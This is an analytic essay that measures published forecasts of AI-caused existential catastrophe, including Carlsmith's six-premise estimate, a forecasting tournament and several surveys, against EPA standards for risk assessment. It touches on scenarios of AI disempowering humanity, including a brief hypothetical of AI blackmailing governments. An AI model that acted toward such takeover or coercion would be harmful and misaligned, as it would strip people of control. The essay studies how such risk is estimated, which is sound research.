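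Ten years stands in for permanence, and a different author might choose thirty. Some such stand-in is necessary because even an exact definition can be impossible to check. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

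Carlsmith warns that overly precise premises can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. The proposed wording would miss a world in which AI systems controlled governments through blackmail but left the power stations alone. An author can address this by publishing a second probability for catastrophes that the wording leaves out. Carlsmith's lower bound already works this way, adding a percentage point or two to the 5.1 percent estimate for the narrow question to give roughly 6 to 7 percent for the broader one.

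### What assumptions and deadlines do to the number

Carlsmith's same probabilities can produce very different headline figures, depending on which premises are assumed true. Making premise 1 certain raises the product to 7.9 percent, and making premise 2 certain too raises it to 9.9 percent. Assuming premise 3 as well brings it to 24.7 percent, and adding premise 4 brings it to 38 percent. That last figure is the chance of existential catastrophe in a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so quoting it as Carlsmith's estimate for our world would greatly overstate the risk he assigns.

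Treating a premise as certain divides the product by that premise's probability. Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of 65 percent, so his estimate rises by about half. If someone gave it 10 percent and agreed with him about everything else, their estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.8 to 7.9 percent. The two disagree only about when advanced AI will be feasible, so their conditional estimates are identical.

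Bates assumes that advanced AI exists, so it should be compared with a Carlsmith figure between 7.9 and 9.9 percent rather than with the 5.1 percent headline estimate. The lower figure assumes only that people could build such systems (premise 1), and the higher one also assumes strong incentives to build them. Bates falls between the two because the existence of such systems makes strong incentives more likely but does not guarantee them. The periods also differ, since Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and Bates's does not.

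The tournament's follow-up survey may overstate how much assuming AGI raises estimates of AI-caused extinction. When respondents assumed AGI by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among AI specialists. But the question, as Hadshar reproduces it, covers "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. In the main tournament, with no assumption about AGI, superforecasters and experts of all kinds had already given the same two figures for extinction from all causes. If respondents took the survey question literally, some of the rise could come from counting causes other than AI.

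Deadlines can have a larger effect than either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up, in which concerned and sceptical participants predicted when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2070 or 2100 therefore includes the transition the concerned group expects but not the one the sceptics expect.

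The same participants were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, at 20 percent against 0.12 percent. When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and widened the outcome to include large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40 and 30 percent, so the gap shrank from a factor of 167 to about 1.3. The organisers changed the period and the outcome together, so these figures don't separate the two effects. They also concede that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

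Two Metaculus questions show the opposite problem, in which different questions get the same answer. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2 percent, as did a question about whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. The first question's period begins when AGI arrives, while the second question does not depend on AGI arriving, so the matching answers do not show that the two groups of forecasters agree.

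### Comparing the published figures

Under condition 7, anyone who compares point estimates with other results has to explain the similarities and differences. Under EPA's fifteenth principle, the analyst should also determine the effect of the differences.

Carlsmith's 5.1 percent is about thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100, but that ratio means little because Carlsmith's estimate is for 2070 and the two differ in other ways as well. If the superforecasters' risk rises in a straight line between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100, it is about 0.17 percent by 2070, and the ratio grows to about thirty. The same adjustment lowers the AI specialists' figure from 3 percent by 2100 to 1.9 percent by 2070, so Carlsmith's estimate goes from 1.7 to 2.7 times theirs.

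Carlsmith's figure must also exclude catastrophes that leave more than 5,000 people alive. If only a quarter of his catastrophes killed nearly everyone, 1.3 percent would remain, which is below the specialists' figure but still well above the superforecasters'. Removing accidents and misuse from the tournament's forecasts would then widen the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters again. Neither source gives the numbers needed for these two adjustments, so a reader cannot tell how much of the thirteenfold ratio comes from disagreement and how much from differences between the questions.

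Hadshar's table lists Carlsmith's 5 percent with the extinction forecasts and roughly 14 percent with the forecasts of catastrophe. The 14 percent is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises, and premise 4 concerns a trillion dollars of damage but specifies no number of deaths. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and Covid killed far fewer than one person in ten. So the catastrophe comparison is much worse than the extinction comparison, even though the superforecasters' 2.13 percent looks like an answer to the same question as the 14 percent.

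The table warns that definitions and dates may differ, and its footnotes give most of them. That satisfies the requirement to explain the differences but does not determine their effect. Condition 7 is therefore only partly met. Both original estimates meet the requirement for point estimates, since they consist almost entirely of them. The comparison between them fails, but it would be easy to fix. The Forecasting Research Institute could put the reworded disempowerment question to its panel of experts, and Carlsmith could state his own probability of extinction by 2100.

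### Matching the probability to the loss

EPA's condition 8 requires exposure estimates to be consistent with the assumptions built into the toxicity figure, such as body weight. Estimates of AI catastrophe use no toxicity figure, so the condition doesn't directly apply to them. But a regulator who used such an estimate to justify a rule would multiply a probability by a loss, and both would have to describe the same event.

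On Carlsmith's estimate, a rule that reduced every AI risk by a tenth would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.51 percentage points. Multiplying this by a world population of 8 billion gives 41 million deaths avoided on average. But Carlsmith did not predict those deaths, because his endpoint includes permanent disempowerment with people still alive. If half of his catastrophes killed everyone and the other half killed no one, the correct figure would be 20 million.

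The tournament's extinction forecast fits this calculation much better because extinction leaves almost no survivors. A tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, multiplied by 8 billion, is about 3 million deaths. The catastrophe forecast gives only a minimum, since "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, there is a 0.38 percent chance that nearly everyone dies and a further 1.75 percent chance that at least 800 million people die. The rule would then prevent at least 4.4 million deaths on average.

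Counting deaths could also leave out most of what worries Carlsmith. His definition concerns the value of civilization's whole future, including people not yet born, and the present population is a poor measure of that.

Premise 6 is a closer parallel to EPA's body-weight problem. Carlsmith allows a 5 percent chance there that disempowerment would not be catastrophic, and his 5.1 percent estimate already includes that allowance. An economist who then reduced the loss because life under AI control might turn out well would count the same possibility twice. The appropriate probability for valuing disempowerment directly is the product of the probabilities for premises 1 through 5, which is 5.4 percent.

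The timing must also match, because regulators usually give later losses less weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss in 2069 has about 31 percent of the weight of the same loss in 2029. Carlsmith gives one deadline and no breakdown of the years before it. The tournament's three dates are more useful here. Of the superforecasters' 0.38 percentage points, 0.35 fall after 2050.

The tournament's extinction forecast meets condition 8 for a calculation of lives lost, except that its timing is coarse. Its catastrophe forecast meets the condition only for a minimum number of lives lost. Carlsmith did not use his estimate for this purpose, and it would fail the condition if someone did. He could fix this by dividing his 5.1 percent among catastrophes that kill nearly everyone, those that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and those that kill fewer, with a probability for each decade.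 A regulator could then attach a separate loss to each. Putting a value on life under permanent AI control would still be difficult, but that is a problem with the regulator's benefit calculation, not with Carlsmith's probability.

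## Whether an outsider can reproduce the result

Condition 2 is mostly about disclosure. EPA wants enough of it that the assessment "might be independently duplicated and verified" (eleventh guiding principle).

"Reproduce" can mean at least three things. A reader can repeat the arithmetic, checking that the published inputs give the published answer. A reader can rerun every step of the analysis from the raw data. Someone can also repeat the judgments, asking other people the same questions in the same way to see whether they give similar numbers. For the town's water, these would mean dividing 10 × 1.5 by 75, rerunning the simulation from the survey of residents, and having a second laboratory test the well.

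EPA requires that an outsider be able to check the arithmetic and rerun the analysis, but not that a second group of experts agree with the first. Its principles accept expert judgment as an input, even though EPA warns that distributions based on it may carry considerable bias. EPA can therefore hardly have expected every panel of experts to give the same opinions.

EPA doesn't say how closely a rerun has to match the original. *Reproducibility in the International Journal of Forecasting* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) sets a strict standard for the journal that published the tournament's results: the same data and code should give exactly the same results. A Monte Carlo analysis can meet that standard only if the analyst records the random seeds, as EPA advises. Without them, two runs of the same code on the same data, with 1,000 draws each, will usually differ slightly.

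The word "independently" also matters, because an outsider who runs the original program will reproduce its mistakes too. Writing a new program from the published description is a harder test. *Reproducibility in forecasting research* (Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) describes two teams who tried this with an earlier forecasting paper. The teams roughly matched each other's results but not the original ones. Boylan and colleagues treat reproducibility as a precondition for replication, since a failure to reproduce a result implies that its authors did not fully specify their methods.

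### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent. His appendix restates the argument in other forms, which are more interesting to check.

The three-premise version has probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.6 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. But this version drops the premise about incentives, so it also covers catastrophes in which somebody builds the dangerous systems without a strong incentive. Its result should therefore be at least as high as the six-premise version's 5.1 percent, which would require a last figure of nearly 23 percent instead of 20. The mismatch is probably due to rounding, since Carlsmith gives all his inputs in steps of five points, and he says that small differences are in the noise. An outsider can find it because Carlsmith published the inputs.

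He also states the three premises in positive form, as the chances that things go well at each step: 35, 65 and 80 percent. A reader who multiplies these gets 18 percent, while Carlsmith reports a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Carlsmith is right, because one step going well is enough to prevent this particular catastrophe. The correct sum is 35 percent, plus 65 percent of the remaining 65, plus 80 percent of what remains after that:

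0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

The appendix gives the answer without this formula. One extra line would have satisfied EPA on that point.

Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that he "played around a bit" with a rough model in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet tool for Monte Carlo analysis. The model drew values for the premises from high and low ranges. In another footnote, he reports that his answer ranges from about 1 percent with low-end inputs to about 40 percent with high-end inputs. The report doesn't include either set of inputs, the distributions he sampled from, or the number of draws.

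A reader cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. Here are two invented sets that both give 1 percent:

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 65% | 80% | 15% | 45% | 30% | 95% | 1.0% |
| Set B | 40% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 95% | 1.0% |

Someone who holds set A mainly expects alignment to be manageable, while someone who holds set B is more doubtful that anyone will be able to build the systems by 2070. If building them by then were certain to be possible, the first person's estimate would rise to 1.5 percent and the second's to 2.5 percent.

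The same problem affects the May 2022 revision to above 10 percent, which came without new premise figures. Doubling premise 3 from 40 to 80 percent would bring the product to 10.3 percent, and so would doubling premise 5. In the first case Carlsmith would have become much more pessimistic about making AI systems safe, and in the second about humanity's ability to recover from a disaster. These changes of mind would call for different responses.

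An outsider also cannot derive one input to the original estimate, the 65 percent for premise 1, because it rests on a forecast of AI progress that Carlsmith's report does not discuss. An outsider can only substitute another number.

The arithmetic behind the 5.1 percent figure therefore meets condition 2. The failures involving the origin of premise 1, the simulation, the low and high inputs and the 2022 revision can all be repaired. A copy of the spreadsheet, six updated numbers and a page on the timeline forecast would probably be enough to fix them.

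### Rerunning the tournament

The tournament's headline numbers are medians of many people's forecasts, with no equation to check by hand, so an outsider needs the forecasts to reproduce them. The organisers released the forecasts on GitHub, in a repository called xpt-lib.

Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains an R package whose main program runs all the code behind the tournament's report. The data files include every group's forecasts, anonymous IDs for the superforecasters and experts, each expert's specialty, and the responses to surveys of the public that accompanied the tournament. Another file has each question's full wording, its resolution rules, and the clarifications forecasters received. Readers still have to consult the report for some details.

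To protect participants' anonymity, the organisers removed the exact time of each forecast and kept only the date. If a forecaster entered 2 percent in the morning and changed it to 1 percent that afternoon, the analysis code could not determine from the date alone which forecast was final. The organisers therefore numbered the submission times in order, labelled each forecast with the stage of the tournament in which it arrived, and changed the code to use these labels.

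On some questions, participants gave a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles together. The forecasting platform sometimes recorded these a few seconds apart, as if they were separate forecasts. The organisers correct for this in their code, but they acknowledge that the code excludes valid forecasts in a handful of cases, so anyone who runs it will exclude them too.

The organisers also warn that a rerun produces "a few minor discrepancies" from the published report, which they attribute to the way different statistical programs store very large numbers. This seems plausible, since most such programs keep only about 16 significant digits. But the code's notes don't list the affected results or the size of the differences. This omission matters more for the smallest forecasts. A change of 0.0001 percentage points would be negligible in the AI specialists' 3 percent for extinction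 by 2100, but it would double the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030.

Because of these discrepancies, the reproduction falls short of Rostami-Tabar's standard of an exact match. The tournament probably still meets EPA's condition, which requires enough information to reproduce the results but sets no specific tolerance for differences. A short table of the known differences would remove the remaining doubt.

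Readers can also check the contradictory head counts in Hadshar's article by counting the IDs in two of the released data files. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts among the 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters, so the article seems to have swapped the two totals.

An outsider who reruns the analysis cannot recover the reasoning behind the forecasts, because the published list of data files does not include the arguments participants wrote to each other.

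### What the Unjournal's evaluators asked for

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published two on the tournament's 2023 working paper: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 29, 2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (August 1, 2024). The summary of these evaluations included a request about whether the data were shared "in a clear and useful way", as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison of the paper's versions by the language model Claude.

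The repository apparently existed by then, but *Deep Analysis* reports that the working paper had no formal statement about where to find the data. The 2025 journal article has one, along with its own replication package, xpt-ijf-replication. Condition 2 requires documentation that readers can easily locate in the report, so the article corrects a shortcoming under EPA's standards, whether or not the Unjournal prompted the change. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluations are unlikely to have been the main cause, because the paper was probably already under review at the journal and journals commonly require such statements.

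Besides requesting data sharing, the evaluators thought that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the aggregation methods were unsuitable, and that the paper should have estimated dependence and carried out more statistical inference. They also asked about attrition, the loss of participants before the end. *Deep Analysis* found no changes in response to any of these points.

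The organisers calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the participants' answers, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the median changes from one sample to the next. The intervals estimate how much the median might have differed with another set of similar participants, not how unsure each participant was. If every participant guessed 1 percent but admitted to having almost no idea, the interval would still be very narrow.

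Because the tournament's forecasts are public, an outsider can act on some of the criticisms without waiting for the organisers. For example, anyone who considers the median unsuitable can apply another method to the same forecasts. For five invented forecasts of 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 2 and 10 percent, the median is 0.4 percent, the mean is 2.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 0.39 percent. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds, so it gives very low forecasts more weight than a simple mean does.

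An outsider can also check attrition. Of the 169 participants, 111 finished all four stages. These were 72 superforecasters (81 percent of that group) and 39 experts (49 percent). If the experts who left were unusually worried or unusually calm, their departure could have moved the experts' median. An outsider could compare the first-stage forecasts of the participants who stayed with those of the participants who left. This would show whether the dropouts were different at the start, though not what they would have forecast in October.

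### What outsiders found in the code of AI 2027

Outsiders have closely examined the published code for a 2025 forecast. In April of that year, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, released a scenario called *AI 2027* and a simulation of when AI developers would build a "superhuman coder", a system better than the best human programmers. The simulation forecasts dates rather than a probability of catastrophe, so its results are not comparable with Carlsmith's or the tournament's.

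In June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique after working through the code. Much of it concerned the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Under one of the model's assumptions, the horizon kept doubling, and each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4, the third 4.86, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whatever its starting length.

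Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 4,096 hours, roughly two years of full-time work. With these illustrative numbers, the starting point makes surprisingly little difference:

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes six months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 72 months | 43 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 22 | 132 months | 54 months |

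Making today's systems about a thousand times less capable adds five years to the forecast in the ordinary version and only 11 months in the accelerating one. Titotal found the same behaviour in the real model, where the accelerating version still predicted superhuman coders within a few years even with a starting horizon of a tiny fraction of a second. Titotal also pointed to places where the code did not match the written description, and to a publicity graph whose curve was not the one the model used. The forecasters replied publicly, accepted some criticisms, disputed others and revised the model.

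This episode is a good argument for the broad reading of EPA's "duplicated and verified". Titotal could run the program and get its output, so the forecast was reproducible in the narrow sense. But people found the problems because they could read the code and test it with absurd inputs. It would be unfair to count the episode against the AI Futures Project while giving credit to a forecaster who published no code. Carlsmith's Guesstimate model could contain the same kind of error, and readers of his report would have no way to find it.

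### Putting the six premises to other people

Carlsmith invited outsiders to review his report and later published their reviews, which included their own probabilities. This nearly repeats the original exercise, since the reviewers read the same text and considered the same premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from far below a thousandth of a percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 75 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the dangers of AI. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the premises, and their median overall probability was lower than Carlsmith's 5 percent.

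The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 75,000, partly because reviewers multiply six probabilities to get each one. To reach 75 percent, a reviewer has to give the six premises a geometric average of about 95 percent. To reach a thousandth of a percent, the average has to be about 15 percent. People often disagree that strongly about a single political question, and six such disagreements in the same direction multiply into the gap between the totals.

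If two laboratories tested the same well and their results differed by a factor of 75,000, nobody would use either number. The argument for rejecting the reviewers' estimates too is that a regulator wants to know the risk, and the six-premise method gives almost any answer depending on who applies it. The counterargument is that the reviewers were using the method to turn their different beliefs about AI into numbers, not measuring a sample. A method that gave Soares and Thorstad the same estimate without changing either man's mind would hide their disagreement.

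Which view is better depends on how much of the spread is noise. If people gave quite different answers when asked again, the method would be unreliable even for recording what they believe. Carlsmith offers some evidence about himself in a footnote, where he writes that his central estimate varies between about 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood" and on which considerations are salient to him at the time. That is a tenfold range from one person using one method, but on a logarithmic scale it covers only about a fifth of the distance between the reviewers' extremes. Some of the remaining spread may come from the vague terms in the premises.

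The tournament offers a rough check on whether groups give similar estimates when asked again. Between the tournament and the survey afterwards, the superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 0.38 to 0.225 percent, and the AI specialists' fell from 3 to 2 percent. Not everyone answered the second time, so this isn't a clean repeat. But each group stayed within a factor of two of its earlier answer, while the two groups remained about eight or nine times apart. Four months of argument had also failed to bring them closer. Together, these results suggest that most of the gap between them is real disagreement.

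Such numbers can depend on how the question is asked. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as odds, in the form "1 in X", the estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for a percentage. The effect is probably far smaller for superforecasters, who are much more used to small probabilities, and for the experts, many of whom had already settled on a view. Finding out how much smaller would require running the same experiment on them. Any attempt to repeat the judgments should therefore use the original answer format as well as the original question.

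Track records also don't show whose judgments to keep. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The median forecast on those short-run questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. This is a decent reason to prefer a group's median to one person's number, but it doesn't help in choosing which group to ask.

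EPA never required other experts to reach the same figure, so the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers does not count against him under condition 2. The spread is best treated as a finding about disagreement, and it affects how people should describe his result. Anyone can check that Carlsmith's estimate is 5 percent, but it is wrong to say that the six-premise argument implies a risk of 5 percent, because Thorstad used the same argument and reached almost zero, while Soares reached more than 75 percent.

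## Whether the experts and their judgments are disclosed

The total from the six premises depends heavily on who supplies the probabilities, so readers need to know whose judgments were used. EPA's condition 2 covers this through guiding principle 6, on expert judgment.

### What EPA asks when judgment replaces data

EPA lets an analyst turn expert judgment into a distribution for an input, or use it to choose a few plausible scenarios and analyse each one separately. Either way, the analyst should be "very explicit about its use".

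A footnote to the principle defines an expert in four parts, taken from a 1996 publication by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. An expert has superior knowledge of the subject through training and experience, has access to the relevant information, and can process that information and use it effectively. The expert's peers, or the people running the study, also recognize the expert as qualified to judge the models and inputs in the necessary detail.

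EPA calls it "critical" to highlight expert judgment where it has an appreciable effect on the outcome, because readers may mistake opinions for measurements. Suppose one town tests its well for a contaminant twenty times and plots the results, which run from 5 to 20 micrograms per litre. A second town draws the same curve from its engineer's guess. Readers couldn't tell the two graphs apart unless each was labelled with its source. Every input to the AI estimates is a judgment, so the final figure should be labelled as one too.

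Principle 6 doesn't say how to choose experts or question them. A task force of agency staff took that up in EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011). The paper is not official EPA policy, and the task force did not want anyone to treat its list of good practices as a rigid checklist. Its main recommendations are these:

- Selection. The organisers state their criteria, and the panel covers the range of credible views.
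- Conflicts of interest. Experts have no financial stake in the answer and nothing else that would make them look partial.
- Preparation. Experts receive papers from every technically legitimate side, and can practise expressing beliefs as probabilities and learn about common biases.
- Protocol. Everyone answers the same written questions, which the organisers have first tried out on at least one person, ideally someone outside the panel.
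- Reasons. The report explains why experts disagree, and says who declined to take part.
- Attribution. The report gives experts' names and employers. Their individual answers may stay anonymous, but the organisers keep a full record for auditors and peer reviewers.

The task force reserves the term "expert elicitation" for a formal process with a protocol and shared evidence, usually run by an independent interviewer. By that definition, Carlsmith's probabilities are expert judgment but not expert elicitation. Principle 6 covers both, so he can still satisfy it.

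### EPA's own example

EPA paid for all of these practices in its study of fine particle pollution, *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006). A contractor interviewed twelve scientists about how many deaths a small reduction in the pollution would prevent. Other researchers in the field had nominated the scientists. Each interview took about eight hours, and the contractor went through the evidence with the scientist before asking for numbers.

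The report lists all twelve experts by name and employer but labels their answers A to L, so readers can't tell who gave which answer. They can see that expert K thought there was only a 35 percent chance that fine particles cause deaths at all, while ten of the other eleven put the chance at 90 percent or more.

The list of names lets readers see that five of the twelve experts had helped write one of the two studies that EPA plotted beside the experts' answers. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, since peers tend to nominate the people who did the best-known work. But because the answers are labeled with letter codes instead of names, an outsider cannot check whether those five trusted the studies more than the other seven did.

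The experts later met and saw one another's answers, which were still anonymous. Four of them then adjusted their judgments, though only one changed the percentiles of his distribution. The project team found that no single expert moved the pooled result by more than 8 percent. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) lists the names of the six outside reviewers. The task force later wrote that such reviewers should examine the process and not "second-guess the expert judgments".

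### The AI estimates on the same list

| | Carlsmith | Tournament | Bates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the numbers | One named author | 169 participants with anonymous IDs | 42 anonymous respondents |
| Selection | He judged his own argument | Forecasting record or specialty | Volunteers from online forums |
| Interests disclosed | Employer and circle of contacts | Bonuses and scoring rules | Entry in a prize contest |
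| Protocol | None | Four stages with written question rules | One questionnaire |
| Reasons | A full report | Summaries by team | Optional comments |

Carlsmith does well on disclosure, though he has no panel to disclose. He describes his figures as "rough subjective credences", and in footnotes he thanks the colleagues who discussed particular points with him. His title page gives his affiliation as Open Philanthropy, which also funds work to reduce the risk he estimates. EPA would want that interest on record, although it is not evidence that he shaded the numbers. He also says that most people he talks to about the subject are already worried. This is probably more useful to a reader than his affiliation, because it identifies a bias that he could have without noticing.

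The tournament's organisers published how they recruited and paid participants, and their full report describes the participants' backgrounds. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This difference matters when the two groups disagree about AI. The published reasons for the forecasts come from teams, so readers can see which arguments people made but not which ones persuaded the forecaster who entered 10 percent.

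Bates found respondents through three online communities where AI risk is a common topic, and later admitted to overlooking a fourth, the AI Alignment Forum. Fourteen of the 42 respondents described themselves as experts, some only "marginally". This falls short of EPA's fourth criterion, because neither their peers nor Bates vouched for their expertise. Bates relied little on these self-descriptions, arguing that no objective definition of an expert was available and basing the main result on all 42 respondents.

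The contest is a more serious concern. A philanthropic fund had offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI, and it treated an estimate below 7 percent or above 35 percent as a major change from its own 15 percent. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent is well below the lower threshold, but a simple mean of the same simulated results is about 9.6 percent, which would not have counted as a major change. Bates mentions the contest in the opening line and reports having committed to the full set of respondents before seeing the results. This disclosure is enough to alert readers to examine the choice of average closely.

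Bates also gives the warning EPA asks for, acknowledging that the 1.6 percent strictly describes what people in these communities believe. The warning matters more for this estimate than for the other two because its main graph, a smooth curve from 5,000 simulations, looks like the output of a physical model but is based on 42 people's opinions.

Even optional comments were valuable. One respondent gave a past date for the invention of artificial general intelligence and explained in a comment that they really did think it already existed. Without the comment, an analyst would normally have discarded the answer as a typing error.

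Carlsmith and the tournament meet the part of condition 2 that concerns expert judgment. Bates does not, but could fix most of the problem by publishing the anonymized survey responses promised in the essay, along with the comments and a line on what qualified each of the fourteen experts.

### Names against candour

The task force did not settle whether each answer should be attributed to a named expert. EPA reports that Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment, thinks accountability requires it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants experts who are willing to be publicly identified with their judgments. Others argue that experts will not answer honestly if they might have to defend a view that departs from the mainstream or embarrasses their employer.

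Both pressures exist in AI. An engineer at an AI company who privately puts the risk at 30 percent might prefer not to say so under their own name. A researcher at a charity founded to prevent AI catastrophe might be just as reluctant to say 0.1 percent. Hubinger published his figure under his own name while working at Anthropic, so anonymity is not always necessary. But people willing to be named may well differ from those who stay silent, and a panel made up only of the former would have its own bias.

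Coding the answers seems the better choice for a panel. The median of 88 forecasts hardly depends on any one of them, so readers lose little by not knowing who gave which. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small group, though. Only 29 AI specialists in the tournament answered the extinction question, and if the organisers published all their names and employers, colleagues might work out who gave an unusual forecast. The organisers could instead publish how many specialists worked for AI companies, universities and campaigning organisations, with the median for each group.

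A single author's judgments can't be hidden among other people's. One benefit of naming Carlsmith is that people could put objections to him directly, and he announced in 2022 that his estimate had risen. Nobody can ask an anonymous respondent to Bates's survey what they now think.

### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists, as one of the key issues, whether a topic has any experts whose knowledge would support an informed prediction. Fine particles clearly had such experts. They disagreed about the size of the effect on death rates, but they had all studied the same kind of thing, and large groups of people had already breathed the particles and died at different rates.

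EPA's task force thinks elicitation can work well when a subject has a body of knowledge but no agreed interpretation, including when the answer depends on uncertain future events. Elicitation may not be worth doing if the experts have too little data to form a judgment. Carlsmith's premises fall at different points between these two cases. Plenty of people have knowledge relevant to premise 1, which is about what AI systems will be able to do. Premise 5 is that AI systems that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone, and nobody has studied a case of this.

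EPA's four-part definition doesn't settle who should answer, because different people satisfy different parts of it. AI specialists have the training, and those inside the leading companies have the best access to information about unreleased systems but also the most obvious financial interests. Superforecasters have shown that they can process information well, but only on shorter-term questions, so their accuracy may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Most also have no special knowledge of AI.

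The choice of experts makes a large difference. The AI specialists' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. For extinction by 2050, the specialists' median was 37 times the superforecasters'. The twelve fine particle experts also disagreed, but the highest of their median effect estimates was only 2.3 times the lowest.

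Specialists in the tournament may have given higher estimates than the superforecasters because they know something the superforecasters don't. It may also be that people who already find AI frightening are more likely to become experts on its risks, a possibility Bates raises about the survey respondents. That would raise the specialists' median even if their expertise taught them nothing about the answer. Both explanations could be true, and the published forecasts aren't enough to separate them. Researchers could test this by asking people for their estimates when they enter the field and again five years later, and by following up with those who leave.

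Combining the groups still involves a choice between them. Suppose every superforecaster said 0.38 percent and every specialist said 3 percent. The combined median would be the larger group's figure, so it would depend on whom the organisers recruited rather than on any evidence about AI. EPA advises caution about combining judgments when experts differ from each other by more than their own stated uncertainty, and wants individual results shown beside any combined one. Hadshar follows the spirit of that advice by reporting a separate median for each group.

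Nor does a larger panel necessarily help. The task force cites an informal survey of 38 elicitations in which almost 90 percent used 11 experts or fewer, and the largest used 24. By that standard both the tournament and Bates's survey are big. But people who read the same forums and the same papers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n of them is as good as averaging this many independent experts:

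n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between respondents were only 0.2, Bates's 42 respondents would provide as much information as 4.6 independent experts. The tournament's 169 participants would be equivalent to 4.9, and adding more people could never raise the figure above 5. The true correlation is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that Bates would have gained more by adding ten respondents who had never visited those forums than another hundred who had.

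The task force also suggests splitting a question so that each expert answers only the part they know about. In its example, dosimetry specialists estimate how much of a chemical reaches the body's tissues, and health scientists then estimate what that amount does. Carlsmith's six premises could be divided the same way, with engineers judging premise 1, economists premise 2, and security specialists premises 4 and 5. This is worth trying, although the research EPA cites is mixed on whether splitting questions improves the answers.

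### How the wording changes the answer

EPA wants the exact questions published because experts may interpret a question differently than the analyst intended, as some of Bates's respondents did with the term "alignment". The wording can also affect their answers even when everyone understands it.

The survey of AI researchers with a median of 5 percent was the work of AI Impacts, a research group that asks specialists about the future of their field. In 2023 it put three versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups of respondents:

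| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version describes one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is 10 percent and the first version's is 5 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts had found the same medians in its 2022 survey, with 149 answers to the first version and 162 to the third. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

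The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, however. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only a fifth. Still, the result is a reason to treat Carlsmith's argument with care. It describes a specific six-step route to catastrophe, and readers who picture each step vividly may think that route more likely than it is.

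The effect was much larger for a question about timing. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls between the two dates, so an analyst who took the probability of premise 1 from such a survey could justify a figure above or below 50 percent, depending on the question chosen.

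The largest effect comes from the answer format in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. People who first saw the odds of some familiar rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

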